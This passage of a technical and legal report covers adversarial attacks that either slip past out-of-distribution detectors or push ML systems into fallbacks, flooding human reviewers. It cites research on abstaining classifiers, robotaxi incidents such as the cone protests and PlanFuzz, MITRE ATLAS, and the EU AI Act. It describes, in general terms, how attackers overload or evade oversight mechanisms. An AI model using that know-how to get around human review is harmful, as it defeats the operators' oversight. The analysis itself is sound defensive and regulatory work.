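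In one of their examples, each input is a single positive number, drawn from an exponential distribution with rate 1.5 for the first class and 0.5 for the second. The attack changes these rates to 1.2 and 0.7. Without abstention, the best boundary for unaltered inputs is about 1.10, which gives a nominal error of 31% and an adversarial error of 40%. If the classifier abstains between 0.6 and 1.6, the nominal error rises to 48% and the adversarial error falls to 24%. The classifier then sends about 30% of unaltered inputs to the fallback.

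The theorem needs a condition that Al Makdah and colleagues do not state, which is that unaltered inputs occur in the added region. Otherwise the nominal error does not rise. If the classes are well separated, as in the image collections above, a classifier can abstain in the empty gap between them without raising that error. The trade-off is therefore unavoidable only where unaltered and attacked inputs overlap.

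Neither definition of adversarial error counts a triggering attack as an error. An attacker who moves a familiar input into the region where the system abstains improves its measured robustness, even though a reviewer then has to handle the input.

### Charging more for rejecting small changes

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, put a price on rejecting altered inputs too. The price never rises as the change gets larger, since a system should be able to classify a barely altered image but may have good reason to reject a heavily altered one. One version charges

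(1 − r/ε)ᵗ

for rejecting an input altered by r. With a budget of 8 steps and t = 2, rejecting an unaltered image costs 1, a change of 2 steps costs 0.56 and a change of 8 steps costs nothing. A simpler version charges the full price up to a set share of the budget and nothing beyond it.

This changed the ranking of existing methods. CCAT, a 2020 method that rejects images on which its classifier has low confidence, did well by the usual measures on handwritten digits. It rejected 1.82% of unaltered test images, and its robust accuracy against changes of up to 0.4 was 75.50% when rejecting an altered image did not count as an error. But an attacker could make CCAT reject 99.30% of the test images with changes of at most 0.02, which is about five brightness steps and a twentieth of the tested limit.

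The table shows the total loss, from 0 (perfect) to 1 (the worst possible). The columns differ in which rejections count as much as a wrong answer.

| Data and budget | Method | Unaltered images only | Changes up to 5% of the budget | Changes up to 10% of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | CCAT | 0.245 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| | CPR | 0.096 | 0.097 | 0.098 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
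| | Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| | CPR | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.433 |

The CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence about real attacks, because a change of 5% of 8/255 is less than half a brightness step, which is too small for a standard image file to store.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues developed CPR, which starts from an adversarially trained classifier and uses PGD to look for a different prediction within a small distance of each input. If it finds one, it rejects the input. CPR tends to reject inputs with large changes, so it does worse when those rejections carry a high penalty. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, with the gradual penalty and t = 2, its loss was 0.133, compared with 0.075 for a robust classifier with a confidence threshold.

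The theory behind CPR shows how much room a system needs. Suppose a two-class classifier rejects everything within δε of its boundary. It must classify changes up to αε correctly, and may reject larger ones up to ε. It can do both for any correctly classified input whose distance from the boundary is greater than

max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}.

The first term keeps small changes from reaching the rejection zone, and the second keeps larger changes from crossing it to the wrong side. With a budget of 8 steps, δ = 1/4 and α = 1/2, both terms equal 6, so an input needs a distance of just over 6 steps, compared with more than 8 for a classifier without a rejection option.

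If the operator cannot tolerate any needless rejection within the budget, α is 1 and the required distance rises to 10 steps, which is more than without a rejection option. The team proved that the bound is tight, meaning that for some data no classifier can do better. So when every forced rejection counts as much as a wrong answer, a rejection option gives no protection against attack.

### When abstaining is free only on injected inputs

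Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, studied an attacker who adds inputs to a stream. In each of T rounds, the system receives either a clean input from a fixed distribution or one that the attacker has chosen freely. It predicts one of two labels or abstains, and then learns the correct label, but never learns who supplied the input. Its error is

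wrong predictions on all inputs + abstentions on clean inputs.

Abstaining on an injected input costs nothing, so the attacker can inject any number of inputs without automatically raising the error.

Suppose the correct label is 1 above some unknown cut-off between 0 and 1, and 0 below it. The system stores the highest input labelled 0 and the lowest labelled 1, and abstains on anything between them, so it never makes a wrong prediction. A system that had to answer every time could be wrong in every round, because the attacker could keep choosing inputs between those two values.

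The system also rarely abstains on clean inputs. Among n clean inputs in random order, only the two closest to the cut-off, one on each side, can fall in the gap left by the others. The chance that the latest clean input is one of them is at most 2/n. Over T rounds, this adds up to at most about 2 log T expected abstentions, or roughly 20 in 10,000 rounds, and injected inputs can only narrow the gap.

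For more complicated rules, the limits depend on the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the possible rules can label in every combination. If the system knows the distribution of clean inputs, Goel and colleagues guaranteed at most d² log T expected mistakes and 6d expected clean abstentions. In November 2026, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved this to

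mistakes ≤ d · log(1 + β)/log(4/3) and expected clean abstentions ≤ 2T/β,

where the designer chooses β. With d = 1 and 10,000 rounds, setting β to 10,000 allows at most 32 mistakes and two expected clean abstentions. Setting it to 100 halves the mistakes to 16 but allows up to 200 abstentions.

Knowing what clean inputs look like can provably reduce error. Edelman and Goel (2026) showed in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that without it, the total error for some rules with d = 1 must grow at least in proportion to √T. Their attacker hides one block of clean inputs among about √T blocks that look equally plausible. In a typical round, abstaining has about a 1/√T chance of wasting a clean input, and predicting has a similar chance of being wrong. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000, while log T is about 14.

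*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of rules with a finite VC dimension d when the clean distribution is unknown, with errors that grow roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. Blanchard and colleagues then found the exact trade-off against attackers who choose their injections in advance. If mistakes grow as Tᵅ, abstentions on clean inputs must grow as d · T^(1−α). For example, if d = 1 and we ignore constants, a system running for 10,000 rounds can have about 100 mistakes and 100 abstentions on clean inputs, or 10 mistakes and 1,000 such abstentions. For attackers who adapt as they go, the team proved nearly matching limits only for some classes of rules, including linear classifiers.

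These systems abstain when they cannot safely infer an input's label. They don't decide whether the input is familiar, so they may answer a very unusual one if every plausible rule gives it the same label. The guarantees also assume that some rule in the chosen class is always right and that the system keeps receiving correct labels, which a deployed detector may never get.

Not counting abstentions on injected inputs as errors suits the example that Blanchard and colleagues give, a processor that guesses which branch of a program will run next. If the processor abstains, it just waits for the answer, as it would if it never guessed. The rule doesn't suit a system that sends abstentions to a review team. If an attacker injects 9,000 of 10,000 inputs and the system abstains on all 9,000, the error does not increase, but the reviewers receive 9,000 extra cases.

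## Evidence from deployed systems

Most of the public evidence from systems in use concerns robotaxis. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that these cars generally stop and signal for remote help when their software is uncertain how to proceed. An attacker could therefore set off two fallbacks, a safe stop and a human review.

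None of these cases has all three features of a close match to the triggering attacks in the experiments: an outsider sets off the fallback on purpose, the input still looks ordinary, and an OOD detector wrongly flags it.

| Case | Deliberate | Scene looked ordinary | OOD detector involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones on robotaxis, San Francisco, 2023 | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Robotaxis boxed in, Denver, 2026 | Yes | No | Unknown |
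| Power cut, San Francisco, 2025 | No | No | Unknown |
| Objects beside the road, tests of open-source driving software, 2022 | Yes (researchers) | Yes | No |

### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In 2023, an anonymous San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel found that a driverless car stops if someone puts a traffic cone on its bonnet. The group was protesting against the expansion of Waymo and Cruise, which ran robotaxis in the city. In July it posted a video of the method, as Taylor reported in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (2023).

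The group stopped dozens of cars in a few months, according to *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, an NPR story republished by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. In one case, two people ran into the street, put a cone on an empty car and cycled away. The car flashed its orange lights and stayed where it was. NPR reported that a car remains stuck until someone removes the cone, but according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*, a technician has to come and reset it.

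The method is slow because somebody has to reach each car. A reporter for Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, joined four people on one of these outings. They met at about 9:30 p.m. and found their third and last car at 10:40. NPR reported that Cruise ran about 300 cars at night and Waymo about 100, so three cars were less than 1% of the total.

The protests are good evidence that outsiders can force a safe stop without knowing anything about the model. They are much weaker evidence about OOD detectors, because neither company told NPR why the cones worked. The cones may have blocked a sensor, or the software may have had a rule against driving close to cones. If a detector did flag the scene, it was arguably right, since a cone on the bonnet is unusual and stopping is a sensible response.

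Some vehicle designs include such a detector. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe one that compares the car's behaviour with a model of normal driving and hands control to a backup module when the difference is too large. They warn that an inaccurate model of normal driving can cause many false alarms. They tested the design on a laboratory car, so their work provides little evidence about what robotaxi companies use.

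Cones were still stopping robotaxis in late 2026. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) reports that police believe one man has thrown eggs at Waymo cars at least 30 times since the company began service in Denver in September. The man also pulls his own car in front of a robotaxi and then traps it with cones, according to *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026). This is a weaker example than the San Francisco protests because a car in the way would stop a human driver too.

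### Harmless objects beside the road

In *Too Afraid to Drive* (presented at the NDSS security conference in 2022), Wan, Shen and colleagues looked for objects that leave the road clear but still make a self-driving car stop, or give up a turn or lane change it needs. Their attacker can put down cardboard boxes, park bicycles, stand near a crossing or drive behind the car, but doesn't tamper with its sensors or software.

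The team tested three planners from two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. A planner is the part of the software that decides when to cruise, stop or change lanes. Their testing tool, PlanFuzz, works as follows:

1. It starts from a simulated driving scene in which the planner makes a normal decision.
2. It adds objects under rules that give the planner no good reason to change that decision.
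3. It measures how close the planner's code came to changing the decision anyway.
4. It alters the objects to bring the planner closer, and repeats the test.

PlanFuzz found nine flaws, at least one in each of the three planners. Eight could keep a car from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently, and the ninth could cause an emergency stop. Starting from suitable scenes, it took PlanFuzz an average of 46 seconds to find each flaw. A general-purpose testing tool found none of them in 24 hours.

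One of Apollo's flaws comes from a fixed safety margin. The planner assumes the car is 2.11 metres wide and keeps 0.4 metres away from stationary objects. If a box stands at each edge of a 2.7-metre lane, the planner subtracts 0.8 metres, leaving 1.9 metres of usable width. It treats the lane as blocked, although the real gap is 0.59 metres wider than the car. It also treats the lane as blocked when the boxes stand 10 centimetres outside it on each side, because the usable width is then 2.10 metres, 1 centimetre too narrow.

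Autoware's margin is 1.2 metres, so each box can stand more than 80 centimetres outside the same lane. In a simulation, an Autoware car stopped about ten metres before the boxes and had not moved half an hour later. In another test, two bicycles parked beside an empty junction kept an Apollo car at a stop sign indefinitely because its planner was waiting for them to go first.

The team also collected data by manually driving a real car along a marked lane in a car park, with a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside the lane. When they ran Autoware on the recorded laser scans, its planner output a decision to stop in every frame.

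These results show that a car can recognise every object correctly and still stop needlessly. They do not show how easily an attacker could set off an OOD detector, because the planners follow programmed rules. Wan and colleagues also cite a video of a Waymo car stuck on a public road for more than ten minutes because of cones that were not blocking its way. Its display showed the surroundings correctly, so they suspected the planner. The car called for remote help twice, which made the situation worse, and the company had to send a road crew.

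Eight of the nine flaws came from over-cautious settings or rules and are hard to fix. A smaller margin would prevent some needless stops, but might bring the car too close to a real hazard. An operator who lowers a detector's threshold faces a similar choice. Wan and colleagues suggested a margin that changes with the car's speed, but left this to later work.

### A power cut that overloaded the human helpers

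On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the cut affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights on. There was no attacker, but the event showed what can happen when many cars need the same fallback at once.

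Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Human "fleet response" agents answer the cars' questions, as Insurance Journal explained in *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). On the day of the San Francisco outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but their requests for confirmation came in a burst that created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the traffic jams. Waymo eventually paused the service, had its cars pull over, and returned them to their depots in groups.

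A support team that can handle unrelated requests may fall behind when the requests have a common cause. Suppose 1,000 cars each have a 1% chance of requesting help in any minute, and the team can answer 20 requests a minute. If the requests are independent, about ten arrive in a typical minute, and more than 20 arrive in about 0.15% of minutes. If a power cut raises each car's chance to 5%, about 50 requests arrive every minute, and the backlog at first grows by about 30 a minute.

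These numbers are invented. Waymo did not say how many requests it received, how many agents it had or how long the cars waited, so outsiders can't work out how small a disturbance would have been enough to cause the backlog. To cause a similar one, an attacker would also need a way to affect many cars at once, which the cone protesters did not have.

The delays can also cause more delays. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. A blocked car may then need remote help too, even if its own software had no trouble with the dark signals. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the remote helpers deal with each car separately.

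Koopman called the stoppage an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Insurance Journal that the stoppage showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote help.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller. It began giving its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This changes how the cars respond to one known situation, so it is more selective than lowering a detector's threshold for every unfamiliar scene. But it could create a new target if attackers found a way to fake the information about power cuts.

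### Chaff data in MITRE's catalogue of attacks

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The ATLAS entry *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* describes flooding a system with data that sets off many detections, to waste the time of the analysts who check them. The entry also covers AI agents, which an attacker can flood with minor events or with actions that need a human's approval.

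In September 2025, MITRE began rating the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels: "Feasible" means a technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. The table gives the ratings for the most relevant techniques in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), as of July.

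| Technique | Rating |
|---|---|
| Spamming a system with chaff data | Feasible |
| Optimising an input with full access to the model | Demonstrated |
| Optimising an input through queries | Demonstrated |
| Optimising an input on substitute models | Demonstrated |
| Altering an input by hand | Realized |

MITRE does not rate chaff data as a method that real attackers have used, and it gives the three optimisation-based methods only the middle rating, "Demonstrated". These ratings cover attacks on AI systems in general, so "Demonstrated" does not mean that anyone has tried the method on a deployed OOD detector. For example, Sehwag and colleagues tested their attack on Clarifai's live commercial moderation service, but the target was a classifier.

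The ratings may also be out of date. ATLAS has a separate entry for attacks that influence a model through its physical surroundings, and MITRE rates it only as "Demonstrated". The cone protesters arguably carried out such an attack on robotaxis in 2023, although MITRE might not count a protest as an attack or a cone on the bonnet as tampering with the car's data.

### Why missing reports are weak evidence

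None of these cases involves a perturbation optimised against a deployed OOD detector, but such an attack could easily go unreported. If an evasion attack works, the detector raises no flag and the case never reaches a reviewer. The operator sees at most a wrong answer that looks like an ordinary model error. Even someone who looks at the image afterwards may not notice a change as small as 8/255.

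A small triggering attack can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary false alarms. A detector that flags 5% of 10,000 daily inputs will flag about 500, and that number typically varies by about 22 up or down by chance. An attacker who forces 20 extra referrals a day would be hard to notice from the total. Overloading the reviewers usually takes far more altered inputs, so an operator is more likely to notice it. The lack of reported attacks is therefore better evidence that large overload attacks haven't happened than that a few targeted ones haven't.

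A passer-by can't tell whether a stopped robotaxi has a flat battery, is waiting for remote help or has been stopped by an attacker. Waymo cars blocked traffic in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, this time because they had run out of charge (Popa, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, 2026). The operator's logs might show the cause, but the public learns only what the company chooses to explain. Waymo explained the backlog of December 2025 but had not answered NPR's questions about the cones.

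Official records can also miss such cases. Tangermann reported that Denver's prosecutors had brought no charges over the eggs and cones because they found no damage, although they were still collecting evidence. Even where a law such as the EU AI Act requires companies to report incidents, someone first has to recognise that one has happened.

If operators rarely recognise attacks, a lack of public reports is weak evidence that no attacks have happened. For example, if operators had a 2% chance of recognising and publicly reporting each attack, independently of the others, the probability of seeing no reports after 50 attacks would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

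There may also be few attacks to report because simpler methods often work. Someone who wants to stop a robotaxi can use a traffic cone and has little reason to compute a perturbation. Perturbations are more useful against a system that receives uploaded files, where the operator can filter out obvious junk but has to accept files that look ordinary.

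## What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems under attack

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, places its main design requirements on high-risk systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems in fields listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Others are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops or commissions the system and markets it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or a hospital.

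Article 15 sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions fail-safe plans and adversarial examples but not OOD detectors, so providers must infer from general wording their duties regarding attacks that evade a detector or trigger it on purpose. No court has yet applied Article 15 to a high-risk system, because the requirements do not apply yet.

### When the requirements start

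Article 15 was to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did so through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

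| High-risk system | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems in products under Section B of Annex I, such as cars, aircraft and now machinery | Not directly; matching rules are to come through the law for each sector |
| Systems first marketed before the relevant date | Only after a significant change to their design, or by 2 August 2030 if intended for public authorities |

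The amendment kept the wording of Article 15 but changed which products it covers. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so a detector in a factory robot will fall under machinery law. The Commission must add AI requirements to that law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Cars were already in Section B, so Article 15 would not apply directly to a robotaxi in Europe, even though most of the public evidence about attacks on fallbacks comes from robotaxis.

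For products that remain in Section A, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit Articles 9 to 15 because product law already gives equivalent protection. A company that makes a detector for medical scans can't yet be sure how much of Article 15 will apply.

The amendment also changed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether many systems in products count as high-risk. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers them. A detector that brings a surgical robot to a safe stop seems to fit this definition. One that only sorts cases to save staff time probably doesn't, unless its failure would put someone in danger.

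Older systems stay exempt as long as their design doesn't change, and a system's age is counted from when the first unit of its type and model went on the market. A provider that first sells a stand-alone system in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies without meeting Article 15. Retraining the detector to withstand attacks might count as a significant change and end the exemption. If authorities decide that it does, some providers will have a reason not to improve a weak detector.

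### Faults and attacks

Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Recital 75, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when certain anomalies occur or when the system leaves predetermined boundaries. An OOD detector with a fallback is one such mechanism. The European Commission's *Article 15* page has the article's full wording.

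*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) treats mechanisms for fallback and managing uncertainty as mandatory. The Act itself is more permissive, since robustness "may" come from redundancy, which "may" include fail-safe plans. A provider could therefore meet paragraph 4 without an OOD detector if the system is robust enough in other ways.

Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to "alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting the systems' vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against AI-specific problems: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Recital 76 also mentions adversarial attacks and calls for a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risks.

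In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read paragraph 4 as covering unintentional causes and paragraph 5 as covering intentional ones. On their reading, a shift of up to 8/255 in each pixel of an image falls under paragraph 4 if a faulty camera causes it and under paragraph 5 if an attacker does.

Evidence of compliance with one paragraph is therefore weak evidence of compliance with the other. Deliberate changes can move a detector's score much further than random noise of the same size, so a provider that tests its detector only with noisy sensors could have good evidence that it complies with paragraph 4 but almost none that it complies with paragraph 5.

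Paragraph 4 requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence a system's later inputs. This could apply to a detector that keeps learning by storing the inputs it has accepted as new examples of familiar data. If an attacker supplies those inputs, the reference to data poisoning in paragraph 5 seems to fit better.

### How evasion fits paragraph 5

The list in paragraph 5 includes "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". An altered novel input fits this description if the detector counts as part of the AI model. The Act does not define "AI model", so whether the detector counts may depend on how it works.

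Softmax and energy scores are computed from the classifier's own outputs, so it would be hard to argue that an attacker who raises such a score has left the model unaffected. ATD and ProoD use a separate trained network to recognise familiar inputs. That network is also a model, and it makes a mistake when it accepts a novel input as familiar.

ConfGuard's monitor is a harder case because it uses a fixed rule about how fast an engine can wear out, and such a rule may not be an AI model. But an attacker who distorts the engine's predicted life without breaking the rule has still caused the underlying model to make a mistake.

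Applying the Act's requirements to detectors is an inference from its text. Nolte and colleagues lend this some support by arguing that each component of a system needs its own assessment. A provider that assessed only the classifier would miss an attack that evades the detector.

Paragraph 5 begins with a general duty that refers to the whole system, and an evasion attack changes the system's output from a flag to an ordinary prediction. The general duty therefore covers evasion even if a court decides that the detector is not part of the model.

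It is also unclear who counts as an unauthorised third party. A loan applicant who uploads altered documents, for example, has permission to apply. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes robustness under Article 15 as covering users as well as third parties who deliberately try to get around a system's safeguards. Recital 76 refers to malicious third parties, which also emphasises intent. On this view, the applicant's permission to apply does not include permission to manipulate the system that assesses the application.

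### Two readings of a triggering attack

A triggering attack is harder to classify under the Act because the system responds in a way that looks safe. On a narrow reading, a needless but safe stop is not a mistake by the model. The classifier may have been right about the image, and the system handed the case to a human because its confidence was low. Recital 75 supports this reading, since it presents safe interruption as a good response to anomalies, and a tampered input is arguably an anomaly. The Act also aims mainly to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and an extra review often threatens none of them.

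The broad reading starts from the general duty that attackers must not be able to alter a system's performance. The Act defines performance as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the amended Act). A system that is supposed to process loan applications but sends nearly all of them to a human has lost much of that ability. The attacker has also changed an output, because flagging an application affects what happens to it.

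Both readings are inferences from the text, but the broad one has more support in the literature. Nolte and colleagues place denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable to its users, under paragraph 5. Forcing a system into its fallback can have the same effect, although applying their view to OOD detectors is a further inference. *Regulating AI Agents* also interprets Article 15 as being about how systems behave when someone tries to interfere with them, and this interpretation does not require the interference to cause a wrong prediction.

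Other EU cybersecurity law supports the same reading, but only by analogy. NIS 2, the directive on the security of important services, defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes this definition but notes that definitions from other laws do not apply to the AI Act. Recital 76 of the AI Act gives the analogy some support by mentioning attempts to compromise a system's "security properties", which in computer security normally include availability.

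The narrow reading also leaves a gap when combined with the split by intent, because neither paragraph 4 nor paragraph 5 would cover an outsider who shuts down a high-risk system with altered inputs. Such a triggering attack would fall outside paragraph 4 because it is deliberate, and outside paragraph 5 because it is considered too harmless. The narrow reading is also hard to apply consistently. If the detector is part of the AI model when it wrongly accepts a novel input, it should also be part of the model when it makes the mistake of flagging a familiar one.

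The broad reading therefore seems stronger, but the result could depend on the provider's own documents, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A flood of referrals clearly defeats the purpose of a system advertised as handling 95% of applications without review, but a provider that describes its system as passing every doubtful case to a human can argue that it is still working as intended.

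The table applies the two paragraphs to several events. All its results are inferences from the text, based on the split by intent that Nolte and colleagues propose.

| Event | Likely paragraph | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider alters a novel input and the detector accepts it | 5 | Whether the detector is part of the AI model |
| An outsider alters a familiar input and the detector flags it | 5 | Whether a safe stop changes the system's performance |
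| An outsider sends nonsense and the detector rightly flags it | 5, if either | Whether the attacker exploited a vulnerability of the system |
| A dirty lens causes false alarms | 4 | How much resilience is possible |
| The deployer sets the threshold to turn certain people away | Neither | Other articles and anti-discrimination law may apply |

The Act's wording leaves a gap when an attacker floods a system with random images. The detector correctly flags them, but there are too few reviewers to check them all. Because the Act defines an AI system as machine-based, a shortage of staff may not count as a vulnerability of the system. A provider could argue that the shortage is the deployer's problem, even though the review team would face the same backlog if the attacker had altered ordinary images to set off the detector.

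### How much resilience is appropriate

The word "appropriate" limits paragraph 5 in two places. Cybersecurity solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and measures against the listed attacks are required only "where appropriate". The second limit applies only to those measures, so a provider with a good reason to take no specific measure against adversarial examples must still meet the general duty to make its system resilient.

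For example, if a sensor is sealed inside a machine and outsiders cannot edit its digital readings, physical protection could be enough, and adversarial training might be a poor use of money. This argument would be much weaker for a website where anyone can upload a file.

Paragraph 5 does not specify how large a change a system must withstand, how much the attacker is assumed to know, or what share of attacks may succeed. AROS accepted 45% of attacked novel images and ROSS accepted 82%, but the Act sets no threshold for deciding whether either rate passes.

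Complete resilience can't be the standard, because Bhagoji and colleagues proved that if enough familiar and novel inputs lie close together, no detector can stop both attacks on all of them. Article 15 opens by requiring an "appropriate level" of robustness and cybersecurity, which fits this result better. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to ordinary faults, but the general duty in paragraph 5 to resist attackers has no such qualification. Taken literally, the law would require more resilience to attackers than to faults, although attackers are harder to stop.

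*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) criticises the Act's definition of robustness and the related provisions as too vague. Teichmann, in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, proposes tests for judging whether a safeguard is appropriate and state of the art. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk, and the Commission promises further guidelines on how to meet the requirements.

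The vague wording also usefully lets providers choose among defenses. Paragraph 5 refers to measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, so a provider does not have to rely on a hardened network. It can limit how many referrals one account can cause, set an alarm for a sudden rise in the referral rate, or keep extra reviewers on call. Against triggering attacks, these measures may help more than further adversarial training, because attackers can still easily set off some hardened detectors.

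### Risk management

Article 9 requires providers, throughout the system's life, to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them as far as technically feasible, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The duty covers only risks they can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving adequate technical information.

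A provider could hardly call evasion unforeseeable after years of published experiments. The tests of ConfGuard and RedHerring now make it hard to call triggering unforeseeable too. Article 9 covers risks that arise when a system is used for its intended purpose, and a hospital is still using its system as intended when an outsider tampers with the scans.

Article 9 is narrower than the broad reading of Article 15 in one respect, because it covers only risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Forced referrals like those in the ConfGuard test mean a higher bill for planners, which is not in itself such a risk. But the referrals do create one if they delay an urgent diagnosis or keep someone waiting for a benefit they need. A provider could therefore have to protect the same detector better against deliberate triggering in a hospital than in a warehouse.

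Providers must also consider how their measures interact. This matters for detectors such as ATOM, whose training against evasion left it easy to set off. A provider that installed ATOM and tested it only for evasion would struggle to show that it had considered the combined effect of its safeguards.

Testing has to use metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider sets in advance. The choice of metric could determine whether a weak detector passes, since AUROC can stay perfect even when every familiar input sets off the fallback. A more useful test plan would fix the threshold that the deployed system will use and set two limits:

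- the share of altered novel inputs that the detector may accept;
- the share of altered familiar inputs that the detector may flag.

These two numbers measure the risks directly, though Article 9 does not prescribe them. The provider would also have to state the perturbation budget and what the attacker knows, since both limits mean little without that information.

### Instructions and human oversight

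Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to cover the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, and any known circumstances that could affect them. For a system with an OOD detector, the deployer would need to know the referral rate in ordinary use and under attack.

A hospital that knew only the ordinary rate might employ too few reviewers to cope with even a modest attack.

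Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to notice anomalies and unexpected performance, avoid relying too much on the system, and stop it in a safe state. In many systems, the fallback to a human reviewer is part of this oversight.

A triggering attack can therefore weaken the human oversight that the Act requires. Reviewers with a long queue have less time for each case, and a run of false alarms might make them more likely to approve a novel input without looking closely. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act sets no minimum number of reviewers, but one could reasonably argue that a team that can't keep up lacks the necessary support.

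In an evasion attack, the detector accepts the input, so the reviewers never see it. More staff or better training would not help unless the reviewers also checked some accepted inputs. Random checks would give them a chance to notice the attack, at least if a human can easily tell that the input is novel.

### When an attack becomes a serious incident

*Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) counts at least 20 duties in the Act that concern security, safety or robustness. According to the paper, Article 15(5) explicitly requires protection from adversarial attacks, while the duty to report serious incidents relates to them indirectly, since an attack may cause such an incident.

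An incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- someone's death or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is ten days if someone dies, and two days if infrastructure is disrupted or an infringement affects people across several EU countries.

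The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 counts any failure to reach the performance stated in the technical documentation as a malfunction, and gives "temporary system downtime" as one example. A detector that suddenly flags far more inputs than the rate stated in its documentation would probably qualify. But a malfunction has to be reported only if it leads to one of the four harms.

Evasion can meet that condition fairly directly. The draft gives the example of a system that wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, causing a doctor to miss a medical condition. An altered scan that gets past the detector and produces a false diagnosis could cause the same harm.

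Attacks that set off the detector will meet the reporting threshold less often than attacks that slip past it. The draft counts a longer hospital stay as serious harm to health, so a backlog that delays treatment could qualify. The cost of extra reviews would not, because the draft defines harm to property as physical damage or loss. A disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is irreversible, for example because equipment must be rebuilt or essential records are permanently lost. A service that restarts after a few hours, as Waymo's did after the San Francisco power cut, would not qualify even if the Act applied to it. When it is unclear whether a disruption is irreversible, however, the draft calls for an initial report within two days.

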